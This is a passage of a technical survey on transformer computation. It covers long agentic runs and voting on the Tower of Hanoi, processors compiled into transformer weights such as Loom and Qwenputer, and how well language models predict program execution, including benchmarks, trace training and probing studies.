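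Qiao and colleagues also tested the idea on ordinary language models, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. In one version, the model had to answer in a single reply. In the agent version, the same model chose one operation at a time and calculated it in a separate call, and a tool wrote each result into the expression. With 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 23 percentage points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better, or worse, because it had more opportunities to make a mistake.

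Across all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air got 72.9% right alone and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but replies that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. Thirty operations are far fewer than the lengths at which the theorems apply, so the experiment measures reliability rather than what a transformer can express.

### Errors over long runs

An agent can in theory run forever, but each call may go wrong. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error, as in the first section, a model has a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a mistake, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing 10,000.

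In 2025, researchers argued over this problem using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,023 for ten.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, compared models that reason at length before answering with versions that do not, on this and other puzzles of adjustable size. The reasoning models did no better on the easiest puzzles and clearly better on medium ones. Both kinds scored zero on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, success was high up to five or six disks and then collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

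*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests confused reasoning with the ability to write out very long answers, that models had run into limits on output length, and that some puzzles had no solution. One of its human authors credited Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model, with most of the writing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) then asked a model for only a few moves at a time, with 3 to 10 disks and ten attempts at each size. Once the puzzle was beyond the model's ability, the model used fewer tokens because it failed early.

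A small, constant error rate per move can cause a collapse of this kind without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would solve six disks 53% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. So the critics are right that a score of zero does not show that the model lacks the method. But a computer must also carry out the method, and the models could not do that for a thousand moves.

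*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. MAKER asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other.

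If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which is roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured for short replies.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
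|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, so much longer runs would not need much more computation per move. Voting plays the same role as the rounding that restores signals in a digital circuit.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If a model tends to give the same wrong answer to a question, voting makes that answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict, mostly when they accepted very long replies or repaired badly formatted ones. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. They therefore discarded any reply that reached 750 tokens or broke the format. Even so, one move took 18 rounds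 of voting.

The task also suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, each move depended on only a small amount of information, and an ordinary program did all the storing, looping and vote counting. They could also estimate the error rate in advance because they knew the right answer to every step. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) uses the same puzzle but accepts any legal sequence of moves that reaches the goal. Many practical tasks can also be solved in more than one way, but they rarely come with a list of legal moves, and someone still has to divide them into steps small enough for a model to get right most of the time.

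## Computers compiled into transformer weights

The systems in the previous section carry out long, exact computations by calling a trained model repeatedly and catching its mistakes. Another approach is to calculate the weights directly instead of training them, which is possible when you know exactly what each layer should do. Siegelmann and Sontag did this for their recurrent network in the 1990s. Researchers have now done it for transformers, and some of the resulting models are working processors.

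In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. One operation chooses which positions each position looks at, as an attention head does. Another combines the values found there, and the rest are calculations at a single position, as in a feedforward layer. A RASP program can reverse a string of n letters by having position i look at position n + 1 − i and copy its letter. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers know in advance how the resulting networks work, so they can use them to test methods of analyzing trained ones.

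Each operation in a RASP program uses up part of a layer, so the network's depth limits how long the program can run. Giannou and colleagues removed this limit in 2023 by running a transformer in a loop, with the output of each pass as the input to the next. Their ten-layer transformer carries out one instruction, SUBLEQ, per pass. SUBLEQ subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b, stores the result at b, and jumps to instruction c if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ alone is enough for a Turing-complete computer if the memory is unlimited, but programs written with it are long. Adding x to y takes three instructions, which subtract x from a cell holding zero, subtract that cell from y, and subtract the cell from itself to clear it. Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, recalls in *Weight-Space Micromachines* (2026) that picking the weights by hand was "quite painful".

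### Twenty-two instructions in eight layers

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) increased the number of instructions from one to 22 and cut the number of layers to eight. The whole machine is a grid of numbers, with 155 rows and 1,024 columns in the default version. Each column is a location with its own address. The first 32 columns are a scratchpad, the next 64 hold one 8-bit whole number each, and the other 928 hold the program, one instruction per column. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction and returns the updated grid. The scratchpad includes a program counter, which is the address of the next instruction, and the machine stops when the counter reaches 0.

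Loom stores its program in the grid, so the same weights run any program that fits. In this respect it is closer to Turing's universal machine than to the Neural Turing Machine.

Like Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, Loom writes each binary digit as −1 or 1 and finds an instruction with an attention head that compares the program counter with every column's address. A wrong address scores at least 2 less than the right one. Loom multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, so a column with one wrong digit in its address gets about one 500-millionth as much attention as the right column.

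Suppose the program counter is 96 and column 96 holds the instruction SUBLEQ 40, 41, 200. Column 40 holds 3 and column 41 holds 5.

| Layer | Job | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the instruction | Copies 40, 41 and 200 from column 96 to the scratchpad |
| 2 | Read the numbers and decode the instruction | Reads 5 and 3 and places them in the two subtraction registers |
| 3 | Follow pointers | Has no pointer to follow, and rounds both registers to exact values |
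| 4 | Subtract | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 5 | Write | Stores 2 in column 41 |
| 6 | Test the result and add one to the counter | 2 is above zero, so no jump; 96 + 1 = 97 |
| 7 | Choose the next instruction | Sets the counter to 97 |
| 8 | Round | Returns memory and counter to exactly −1 or 1 |

Layer 4 finds all eight binary digits of the answer at once, whereas people subtracting on paper work from right to left and borrow when needed. For the digit worth P, it takes that digit and everything to its right in both numbers, then subtracts the second part from the first to get D. The answer's digit is 1 if D is at least P or between −P and −1, and 0 otherwise. For the digit worth 2 in 5 − 3, the parts are 01 and 11, so D is 1 − 3 = −2 and the digit is 1. For the digit worth 4, the parts are 101 and 011, so D is 5 − 3 = 2 and the digit is 0.

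The layer makes these comparisons with the ReLU function, max(0, z). For any whole number t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 if t is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Three comparisons, or six units, are enough for each digit. Turkcan checked the subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Most of the trained Neural GPUs failed on long carries, but this method handles them because it doesn't have to pass information from digit to digit. It needs D to be exact, so in 32-bit arithmetic it would fail for numbers a little over 20 bits long.

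The other instructions reuse the same subtraction. To copy a number, layer 2 sets up layer 4 to subtract 0 from it. To add a number, layer 4 subtracts its negative, and to increase a number by one, it subtracts −1. This reuse allows 22 instructions to fit into fewer layers than Giannou and colleagues needed for one instruction.

The STORE instruction writes to an address that the program has calculated. Without it, a program needs about 400 instructions instead of four to change a cell of a Sudoku grid, because it has to test for each of the 81 cells separately. Adding STORE cut Turkcan's Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

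Loom passed all of Turkcan's 111 tests, which ran for up to 1,000 instructions. The rounding in layer 8 corrects any value within 0.1 of −1 or 1, so small errors do not carry over from one instruction to the next. Loom takes about 10 milliseconds per instruction on a gaming graphics card. A simple 3D shooting game needs about 500 instructions per update, so each update takes about five seconds. Turkcan also wrote an interpreter that runs the same instructions without the transformer, to check the results and to run interactive programs quickly.

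Loom is a finite automaton because its grid has a fixed size. Doubling the number of columns makes every address one digit longer, adds nine rows and changes the weights. Under the uniform reading from the previous section, Loom is therefore a family of machines, none of which is Turing-complete.

### An interpreter that never erases

Loom overwrites its memory, which ordinary language models cannot do because they only add tokens to a text. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a post from the company Percepta, describes a small transformer that works within this limit. It has seven layers with 18 attention heads each, and it runs WebAssembly, a low-level language into which compilers can translate C. The transformer receives the program as tokens and writes a record of each step, using at most five tokens per instruction. Transformers that simulate Turing machines by chain of thought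 work the same way, but here each step is an instruction of a modern computer.

WebAssembly does its arithmetic on a stack. To calculate 3 + 5, the program pushes 3, pushes 5, and then adds them. The trace records each result and the change in the stack's depth.

| Instruction | Value recorded | Change in depth | Depth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| Push 5 | 5 | +1 | 2 |
| Add | 8 | −1 | 1 |

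An attention head computes the stack depth, which the trace doesn't record, by averaging all the changes in depth so far and multiplying by the number of tokens. When the model reaches "add", the depth is 2, so the model has to find the latest values stored at stack positions 1 and 2.

For that, it needs a lookup by address. A token that stores a value at address j offers the key (2j, −j²), and a token that wants the value at address i asks with the query (i, 1). Multiplying the pairs and adding gives the score

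2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The score is highest when j equals i, because any other j subtracts a positive amount. For i = 5, the keys for addresses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 score 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21.

If a program has written to address 5 twice, both entries score 25, and hardmax attention would average the old value with the new one. Adding a small bonus to the scores of later tokens, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, makes attention pick the new value. The bonus must always stay below 1, the smallest gap between the scores of the right address and a wrong one.

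Two-number keys make the lookup fast. Each key is a point in a plane and the query is a direction, so the best match is the point furthest in that direction. That point always lies on the outer boundary of the set, called the convex hull. Along the boundary, the score rises to a peak and then falls, so a program can find the peak by repeatedly halving the range left to search. This takes about 20 comparisons among a million entries, while ordinary attention compares the query with all of them. Over a trace of a million tokens, each head would make about 20 million comparisons with this search and about 500 billion with ordinary attention.

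Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, which is at least 6,000 instructions per second. The system solved every puzzle in benchmarks of hard Sudokus, and it solved a famously difficult one in under three minutes. The claimed "exponentially faster inference" is relative to ordinary attention. The processor itself can run billions of instructions per second, so running a program through the transformer is at least tens of thousands of times slower than running it directly.

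Tzamos also states that if the compiled solver is correct, so is the transformer's execution of it. This holds as long as the arithmetic is exact, which limits the size of the memory. The score contains products of addresses, so 32-bit numbers keep it exact only for addresses up to about 2,900, and 64-bit numbers for addresses up to tens of millions. Tzamos writes that two-dimensional attention is enough for Turing-completeness, but an unlimited tape would need keys of unlimited precision, just as Siegelmann and Sontag's network needed numbers of unlimited precision.

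The post says at one point that the model "learns" the interpreter, but it also describes how the weights were compiled, so the result is not evidence about training. According to austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, an independent version with 12 instructions needed only 964 weights, also compiled, and its traces exactly matched those of an ordinary interpreter.

### Arithmetic in a model that already talks

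Neither Loom nor Percepta's interpreter can hold a conversation. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) inserted a calculator into two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. The calculator adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers of up to six digits, but it can multiply two numbers only if they have at most seven digits in total.

Both models represent each token as a list of 2,560 numbers. Sah adds 1,140 numbers to the list in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and runs the calculator in the added part so that it doesn't disturb the original numbers. The main difficulty is that these models rescale the whole list before every layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold from token to token. A circuit designed for an input of 7 might receive 0.14.

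Sah solves this by carrying a reference value of 1 beside each quantity. If the model multiplies everything by 0.02, the pair (7, 1) becomes (0.14, 0.02), and the ratio is still 7. A layer cannot divide directly, but it can closely approximate the ratio by adding up the outputs of many copies of a gate, each tuned to a scale larger than the last by a fixed factor. Rescaling the input only shifts the contributions from some copies to their neighbors, so the total stays almost the same.

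The longer list also changes how the original numbers are rescaled, so Sah corrects for this with a fixed factor. Without that factor, Qwen's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 30 to 276.

For comparison, Sah fine-tuned the same models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

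| | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7 | 73.7 |
| After LoRA training | 42.2 | 61.7 |
| With the compiled calculator | 96.7 | 99.7 |

The training made Qwen worse. It also left both models unable to continue a sentence after giving an answer, whereas the models with the calculator continued at least 98% of the time. But 400 training steps are a light test of what a model can learn. Transformers that Hou and colleagues trained to write out their working got 98% of 100-digit additions right.

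On a separate test of 1,200 problems, a much simpler alternative, an ordinary program that detected the sum and passed it to Python, got every answer right, while the modified Granite got 97.1% right. Rounding explains part of the shortfall, since the calculator's own output was right 99.2% of the time in 16-bit arithmetic and always right in 32-bit.

Exact arithmetic hardly helped with word problems. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, Granite's score rose from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen's from 75.6% to 76.4%. An early version of the calculator halved Granite's score on a sample of these problems because it wrote its answers one digit at a time. Granite's own tokens hold up to three digits, and the model misread the unfamiliar format. The calculator's results were correct in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong.

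Despite the paper's title, Sah's circuit is a calculator rather than a processor, because it has a fixed depth and no loops and so can't run a program. Agrawal (2026), in *Qwenputer*, added a processor to Qwen 3.5 4B in 11 additional layers, using the RISC-V instruction set found in many real chips. Most of Qwen's layers contain a linear recurrent network whose state is a table, and old values in that table normally fade and blend with new ones. Agrawal sets both the forgetting gate and the write strength to 1 and gives every address a key with a single nonzero entry. Each write then replaces one row and leaves the rest unchanged, as a Neural Turing Machine's head does when it is perfectly focused. The processor has run 18 million instructions without an error. QwenPU adds a unit to this processor for working on many numbers at once, and dbreunig, in *nesformer*, compiled the processor of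 the Nintendo Entertainment System into a Qwen model.

Qwen calls the processor for a calculation in the format it learned for calling outside tools. Agrawal tested it on several sets of arithmetic questions. The table gives the percentage correct on three of these sets, each with 40 questions.

| Questions | Qwen alone | Qwen with the built-in processor | Qwen with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large divisions | 72.5 | 97.5 | 95 |
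| Large multiplications | 55 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Long chains of both | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |

On each of these three sets, the scores with the built-in processor and with Python differ by one question. The processor seems to be exact, so the wrong answers with it probably came from the instructions Qwen gave it or from how Qwen copied the result.

### Why not just call Python?

An obvious objection to these results is that calling an ordinary interpreter is simpler, about as accurate and much faster. Python did better than the compiled calculator in Sah's test and about as well as the built-in processor in Agrawal's, and Turkcan uses an ordinary interpreter whenever speed matters. All of these transformers also run on ordinary computers, which therefore simulate a processor indirectly, through a neural network.

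Running a program inside a transformer can take a very large number of tokens. QwenPU can run a small language model with 260,000 weights as a C program inside Qwen. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) report in *LM²* that this takes about 25,000 Qwen tokens for every character the small model writes. They avoided this overhead by training a small network with whole-number weights and units that are either on or off, then compiling it directly into the layers of a larger network. The compiled network writes one character per token, but it predicts text less well than the model QwenPU runs. Together with its host model, it takes up 18.1 GB, while the host's own 0.8 billion weights need about 1.6 GB.

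One of Tzamos's replies is that a model that has to call a tool cannot compute, just as building airplanes did not enable humans to fly. This is a weak argument for compiled weights, because a compiled interpreter is as much a separate machine as an airplane is. Agrawal left Qwen's original weights unchanged, so they gained no new ability from having the processor in the same file. Qwen sends requests to the processor in its layers just as it would to one on a server.

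Tzamos also argues that execution inside the model is transparent because every step appears in the trace, whereas a tool returns only an answer. But an ordinary interpreter can print its steps too, and many do for debugging. Compiled weights also don't have to show their steps. Sah's calculator writes no trace, and Agrawal's software hides the processor's trace from Qwen's own layers.

A better argument is convenience. A model with a built-in interpreter needs no separate server or sandbox, so it can be distributed as one file and run offline. In practice the advantage is only partial, because Qwenputer needs a small driver program, LM² needs a routing program, and Python also runs offline.

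The most promising reply is that a component inside the network can do things that a tool cannot easily do. Papailiopoulos had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write small circuits into the weights of small open models. One was a calculator that raised accuracy at multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. Some circuits act on the model's internal numbers without producing any text. One of these detects likely mistakes and makes the model reconsider, which raised a GSM8K score from 52% to 56%. The model can also learn by reinforcement when to rely on each circuit. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights reached 80% on GSM8K when trained with the circuits attached and 68% when trained without them.

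That is a large gain, but the comparison is with a model that had no help. Showing that the circuits' location matters would require a comparison with the same model trained to use an ordinary calculator as a tool. A further obstacle to training Percepta's interpreter is that its hardmax lookups select only one entry, which gives gradient descent no signal about the others.

Turkcan suggests building fixed rules, such as traffic rules, into perception networks, which interpret data from cameras and other sensors, so that the rules always execute correctly. The rules would execute correctly, but they would act on what the trained part of the network perceived, so a rule about pedestrians would do nothing for a pedestrian the network failed to detect. An ordinary program that checks the network's output has the same weakness but is easier to inspect.

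On present evidence, the objection holds if the goal is only for a language model to get sums right. It is weaker against circuits like the mistake detector, and it doesn't apply to using compiled networks to find out what transformers can express.

### Exact, but not learned

These constructions are unusually convincing evidence about expressibility because the weights exist and anyone can run them. The theorems in the section on chain of thought often rely on precision that grows with the text or on enormous numbers of tokens. Qwenputer uses the same kinds of layers as Qwen, fits on one graphics card, and ran 18 million instructions correctly. A fixed transformer with ordinary numerical precision can therefore be very reliable, at least if something restores its values to exact ones before errors build up.

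None of this shows that training would find such weights. Only about 8,000 of Loom's 4.7 million weights are nonzero, and they take just 27 different values. Nothing in ordinary gradient descent favors a pattern like that, and a nearly correct version would be of little use if rounding could not remove its errors. There is some evidence that training can find smaller pieces. Back de Luca and colleagues proved in 2025 that two-layer networks can learn to carry out binary addition, multiplication and a subtract-and-branch instruction exactly. Their proof uses a mathematical theory of extremely wide networks, and it covers single instructions, which a loop would have to repeat.

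The constructions also don't show that a model understands the code it runs. Loom executes a Sudoku solver the way a pocket calculator multiplies, without representing what the program is for. Adding a processor to Qwen does not help it predict what a program will do, notice a bug, or choose the right calculation for a word problem. Those abilities would have to come from Qwen's trained weights, and the processor will correctly execute whatever program they send it, even if it is the wrong program for the problem.

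## Language models trained to predict what code does

The processors in the previous section run code without errors because people calculated their weights. Researchers have also trained ordinary networks to predict what a program will do from its text alone, as programmers do when they read code. A network that could do this for every program would have to be a general computer.

### Why there is no general shortcut

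Predicting a program's result is sometimes much easier than running it. Take this Python function:

```
def grow(start, passes):
    total = start
    for i in range(passes):
        total = total + total * i
    return total
```

The call grow(1, 3) goes through the loop three times and returns 6.

| Pass | i | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 |
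| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 |

Programmers call a step-by-step record like this an execution trace. Anyone who notices that each pass multiplies the total by i + 1 can skip the trace, because the answer is start × 1 × 2 × … × passes. But if the loop also contains the line "if the total is over 100, subtract 97", the formula no longer works. The result of grow(1, 6) drops from 720 to 41, and the obvious way to find the new result is to go through all six passes.

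The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that no predictor can find a shortcut for every program. Suppose a predictor K can determine, in far fewer than T steps, whether any given program will answer "yes" within T steps. We can then write a program N that runs K on N's own text and answers "no" if K predicts "yes", and "yes" otherwise. Because K is so fast, N finishes within T steps, so K is wrong about N.

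This is the halting proof from the first section with a time limit added. The limit makes the question answerable, since anyone can run the program for T steps and check the result. The theorem shows only that no method can be much faster for every program. A method that works for every program needs at least roughly T/log T steps on a Turing machine with several tapes, and at least a constant fraction of T steps on models closer to a real computer. Constant-factor savings are possible, for example by treating several neighboring symbols as one.

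The work a transformer does to answer with a single token depends only on the length of its prompt. Changing range(10) to range(1000000000) adds eight digits to the prompt but makes the program run 100 million times longer, so a model that answers at once must fail on some code. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation. But by Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limit, a run of a billion steps could still require tens of thousands of tokens, and the general constructions write at least one token per step. The model must also keep track of the program's variables throughout, as a Turing machine does with its tape.

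The theorem is about the worst case. Many programs people write have shortcuts, at least on some inputs, so a model can correctly predict what a lot of code does without being able to perform arbitrary computation.

### Learning to Execute

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million weights to read short Python programs one character at a time and write the number they print. One program starts with 8,584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567, and prints 25,011. The LSTM had to learn the notation from examples, including that + means addition, so its task would have been the same if each character had been consistently replaced with a different one.

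Zaremba and Sutskever chose programs that a machine with fixed memory could evaluate in one pass. They allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, if-statements and loops. To avoid long runs, they excluded nested loops and kept the number of loop iterations small.

Starting with easy programs and gradually moving to harder ones sometimes gave worse results than training on hard programs from the start. The best method for programs combined this gradual schedule with random examples of every difficulty, so the network always saw some hard ones. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and the expressions more deeply nested.

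On the simpler task of adding two nine-digit numbers, the best method predicted 99% of digits correctly. Zaremba and Sutskever gave the LSTM the correct earlier digits before each prediction, so a mistake could not affect later digits. If 1% of digits were wrong independently, about one ten-digit answer in ten would contain an error.

### What current models predict

CRUXEval (2024), the standard test of how well models predict what code does, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In one half of the test, the model receives a function and an input and must give the output. A Meta model scored 94.3% on that half in 2025, which leaves little room for improvement, so newer benchmarks use longer programs or test predictions about the middle of a run. *CoRE* (2026), for example, has about four questions per program on intermediate values.

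*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests whether models can predict both a program's output and the values of its variables during a run. It uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. For each case, the model predicts the program's output on two inputs, one of which leads to a longer run. For the longer run, it also predicts the values of selected variables partway through a loop and just after it. The models had no tools and could not run code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with missing replies counted as wrong.

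| Model | Shorter run | Longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
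| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Models that had to answer without working through the code did very badly, especially when predicting intermediate values during the run. This fits the argument that a fixed amount of computation is not enough. Reasoning helped a lot, but longer runs were still harder. On Python programs, when reasoning models were given the longer input instead, 339 answers went from right to wrong and 26 went from wrong to right.

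Length may not be the only cause of the errors. A longer input also changes which branches the program takes and how large its numbers get. The questions about variables also require a structured answer with every value correct. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no evidence that the total amount of state a Python program goes through increases errors.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model traced the run. One of the contest programs reads a string of 0s and 1s and adds a number to a running total for each character. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 251,502. On this input, the 0s add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, and every 1 adds 2. A model that detects this pattern after a few passes can calculate 250,500 + 1,002 without tracing the remaining passes.

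The hardest cases came from running one routine in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, on 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right, and every other setting got none.

### Code World Model

Code on the internet rarely comes with a record of what happened when someone ran it. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team therefore trained Code World Model, a model with 32 billion weights, on such records. According to *CWM* (2025), the team ran more than 120 million Python functions on automatically generated inputs and saved the local variables before each line. Each record, or trace, pairs every line that ran with the variables' values, using dots for values that had not changed. The model learns to predict a program's trace one line and one set of values at a time.

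The team also traced contest solutions and the tests of more than 21,000 software projects, and had another model reword 75 million traces as ordinary prose. These traces, together with 3 million records of an AI agent working on software, made up 30% of the 5 trillion tokens in the second stage of pre-training.

The finished model can answer CRUXEval's output questions in several ways.

| How the model answers | Correct (%) |
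|---|---|
| Gives the return value at once, in the trace format | 58.1 |
| Gives the answer at once, in the usual format | 66.6 |
| Writes the full trace | 87.7 |
| Reasons in ordinary language first | 94.3 |

Writing the trace worked far better than answering at once. Reasoning in prose worked better still, but it took an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace.

Other groups have since produced similar training data. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a dataset of 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 programming languages. Each program was run three times, and about 75% of the files were discarded because they gave empty or inconsistent traces. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports training Code World Model and a Qwen model to solve contest problems and to predict the output of their own solutions. Contrary to an earlier finding, the models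 could predict these outputs reliably, though not as well as models trained only to predict outputs.

Trace training clearly teaches models to predict execution, but it has helped them less with writing software. Meta trained smaller, 8-billion-weight versions of its model on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding records of software agents raised the SWE-bench score to 22.1%.

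*Do Code Semantics Help* (2025) found little benefit from traces even on predicting outputs. Google's Gemma 2 got 56.4% of outputs right when fine-tuned without traces, and 51.2% and 57.5% when fine-tuned with two different trace formats. This training was much lighter than Meta's, which may explain the difference. The effect on bug fixing may be small because a software agent can run the code and see the result, so it gains little from being able to predict it. The agent also has to work out what the code should do, which traces don't record.

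### Where written traces fail

Written traces get long quickly. According to *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025), a trace's length is proportional to the number of lines in the program, times the number of passes through the loop, times the size of the data. A program with ten lines, 100 passes and a list of 100 items would produce a trace of roughly 100,000 tokens, close to the 131,000 that Code World Model can take in. Leaving out unchanged values shortens the trace but doesn't help with a list that changes at every step.

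Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, investigated the causes of Code World Model's errors. On CRUXEval, 73% of its wrong predictions involved strings, although strings made up only 46% of the outputs. Rahmani then tested the model on randomly nested functions. On non-string data such as numbers and lists, it got all 70 examples right at a depth of five. On strings, it got 75% right at a depth of two and 25% at a depth of five.

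The likely cause is how the text is divided into tokens. The two characters "-." form a single token on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they fall into different tokens. If the program splits the string at "-.", the separator's token doesn't appear in the string the model receives.

Rahmani also gave the model programs in which every line shuffles the values of five variables. This is the cup problem from the section on chain of thought, written as code. The model's accuracy fell sharply on programs longer than 64 lines. It usually failed by writing down the wrong next line of the program, after which every value was wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and left the model to update the variables, it was still 90% accurate after 128 lines, which corresponds to about one wrong update in 1,200.

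The model therefore updated the variables well but lost track of which line it was on. Loom, the compiled machine, tracks the current line with a program counter, whereas Code World Model has to find the next line by attending to a program whose lines all look much alike. Hou and colleagues had to assume in their proof that a similar difficulty does not arise.

### Looking for program state inside a network

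A model that answers without writing a trace might still keep track of the program's state in its internal numbers. To find out, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a particular fact from those numbers, such as the current value of a variable.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs used five instructions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker) and no loops. Each was preceded by five pairs of grids showing the world before and after the program ran, and the training data left out the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given five new pairs of grids.

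Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read three facts after each instruction the model wrote: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful probe scored 82.3%. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose together with the model's ability to write correct programs.

Another possible explanation for this result is that the model's internal numbers contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe learned to work out the robot's position from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped left and right. In the other they reassigned all five instructions, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They recalculated the robot's path under the new rules and trained new probes on the same internal numbers. If the numbers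 held only a list of instructions, the new rules should have been as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes did worse under both sets of false rules, so the model's numbers contain something about what the instructions really mean. The evidence is the gap between the columns, which ranges from about 2 to 12 points. The 82.3% alone is weak evidence, since the same kind of probe reached 76.1% for a language the model had never encountered. The programs were also at most ten instructions long in training and had no loops, so running one never took more steps than it had instructions.

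In larger models, a probe has an easier way to succeed because the right value may appear in the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared probes with a baseline that picks one of the values in the prompt. On real Python code, which the researchers ran to get the true values, probes of four models did no better than this baseline. On a task about which objects are in which boxes, the probes could often read where an object started (54–87%) but rarely where it ended up (0–29%).

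The one positive result came from six models that tracked a variable through simple Python programs. When they gave the wrong value, a probe could often recover the right one, at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline. But the probe never did better than the models' own scores for the possible answers, which often ranked the right value second, so the result doesn't show that the models had computed the right answer but failed to output it.

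Even when an answer is present inside a model, the model may not be able to use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model short Python programs whose answers were single digits. At each layer, they trained a probe to read the answer. They also copied the internal numbers from that layer into a second run of the model, whose prompt contained the question but no code, and let the remaining layers finish. On average, the probe could read the correct answer 10.7 layers earlier than the first layer from which the remaining layers could produce it. For some programs, the remaining layers never produced the right answer. For others, they produced it from an earlier layer's numbers but not from a later layer's. In the second case, putting the earlier numbers back at a later layer restored the correct answer 47.8% of the time,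 which is better evidence than a probe's score that the model uses them.

These programs also show how little a model can do in one pass. The model formed the right answer and kept it to the end on 61.1% of programs with one level of function calls, but on only 2.5% of those with three.

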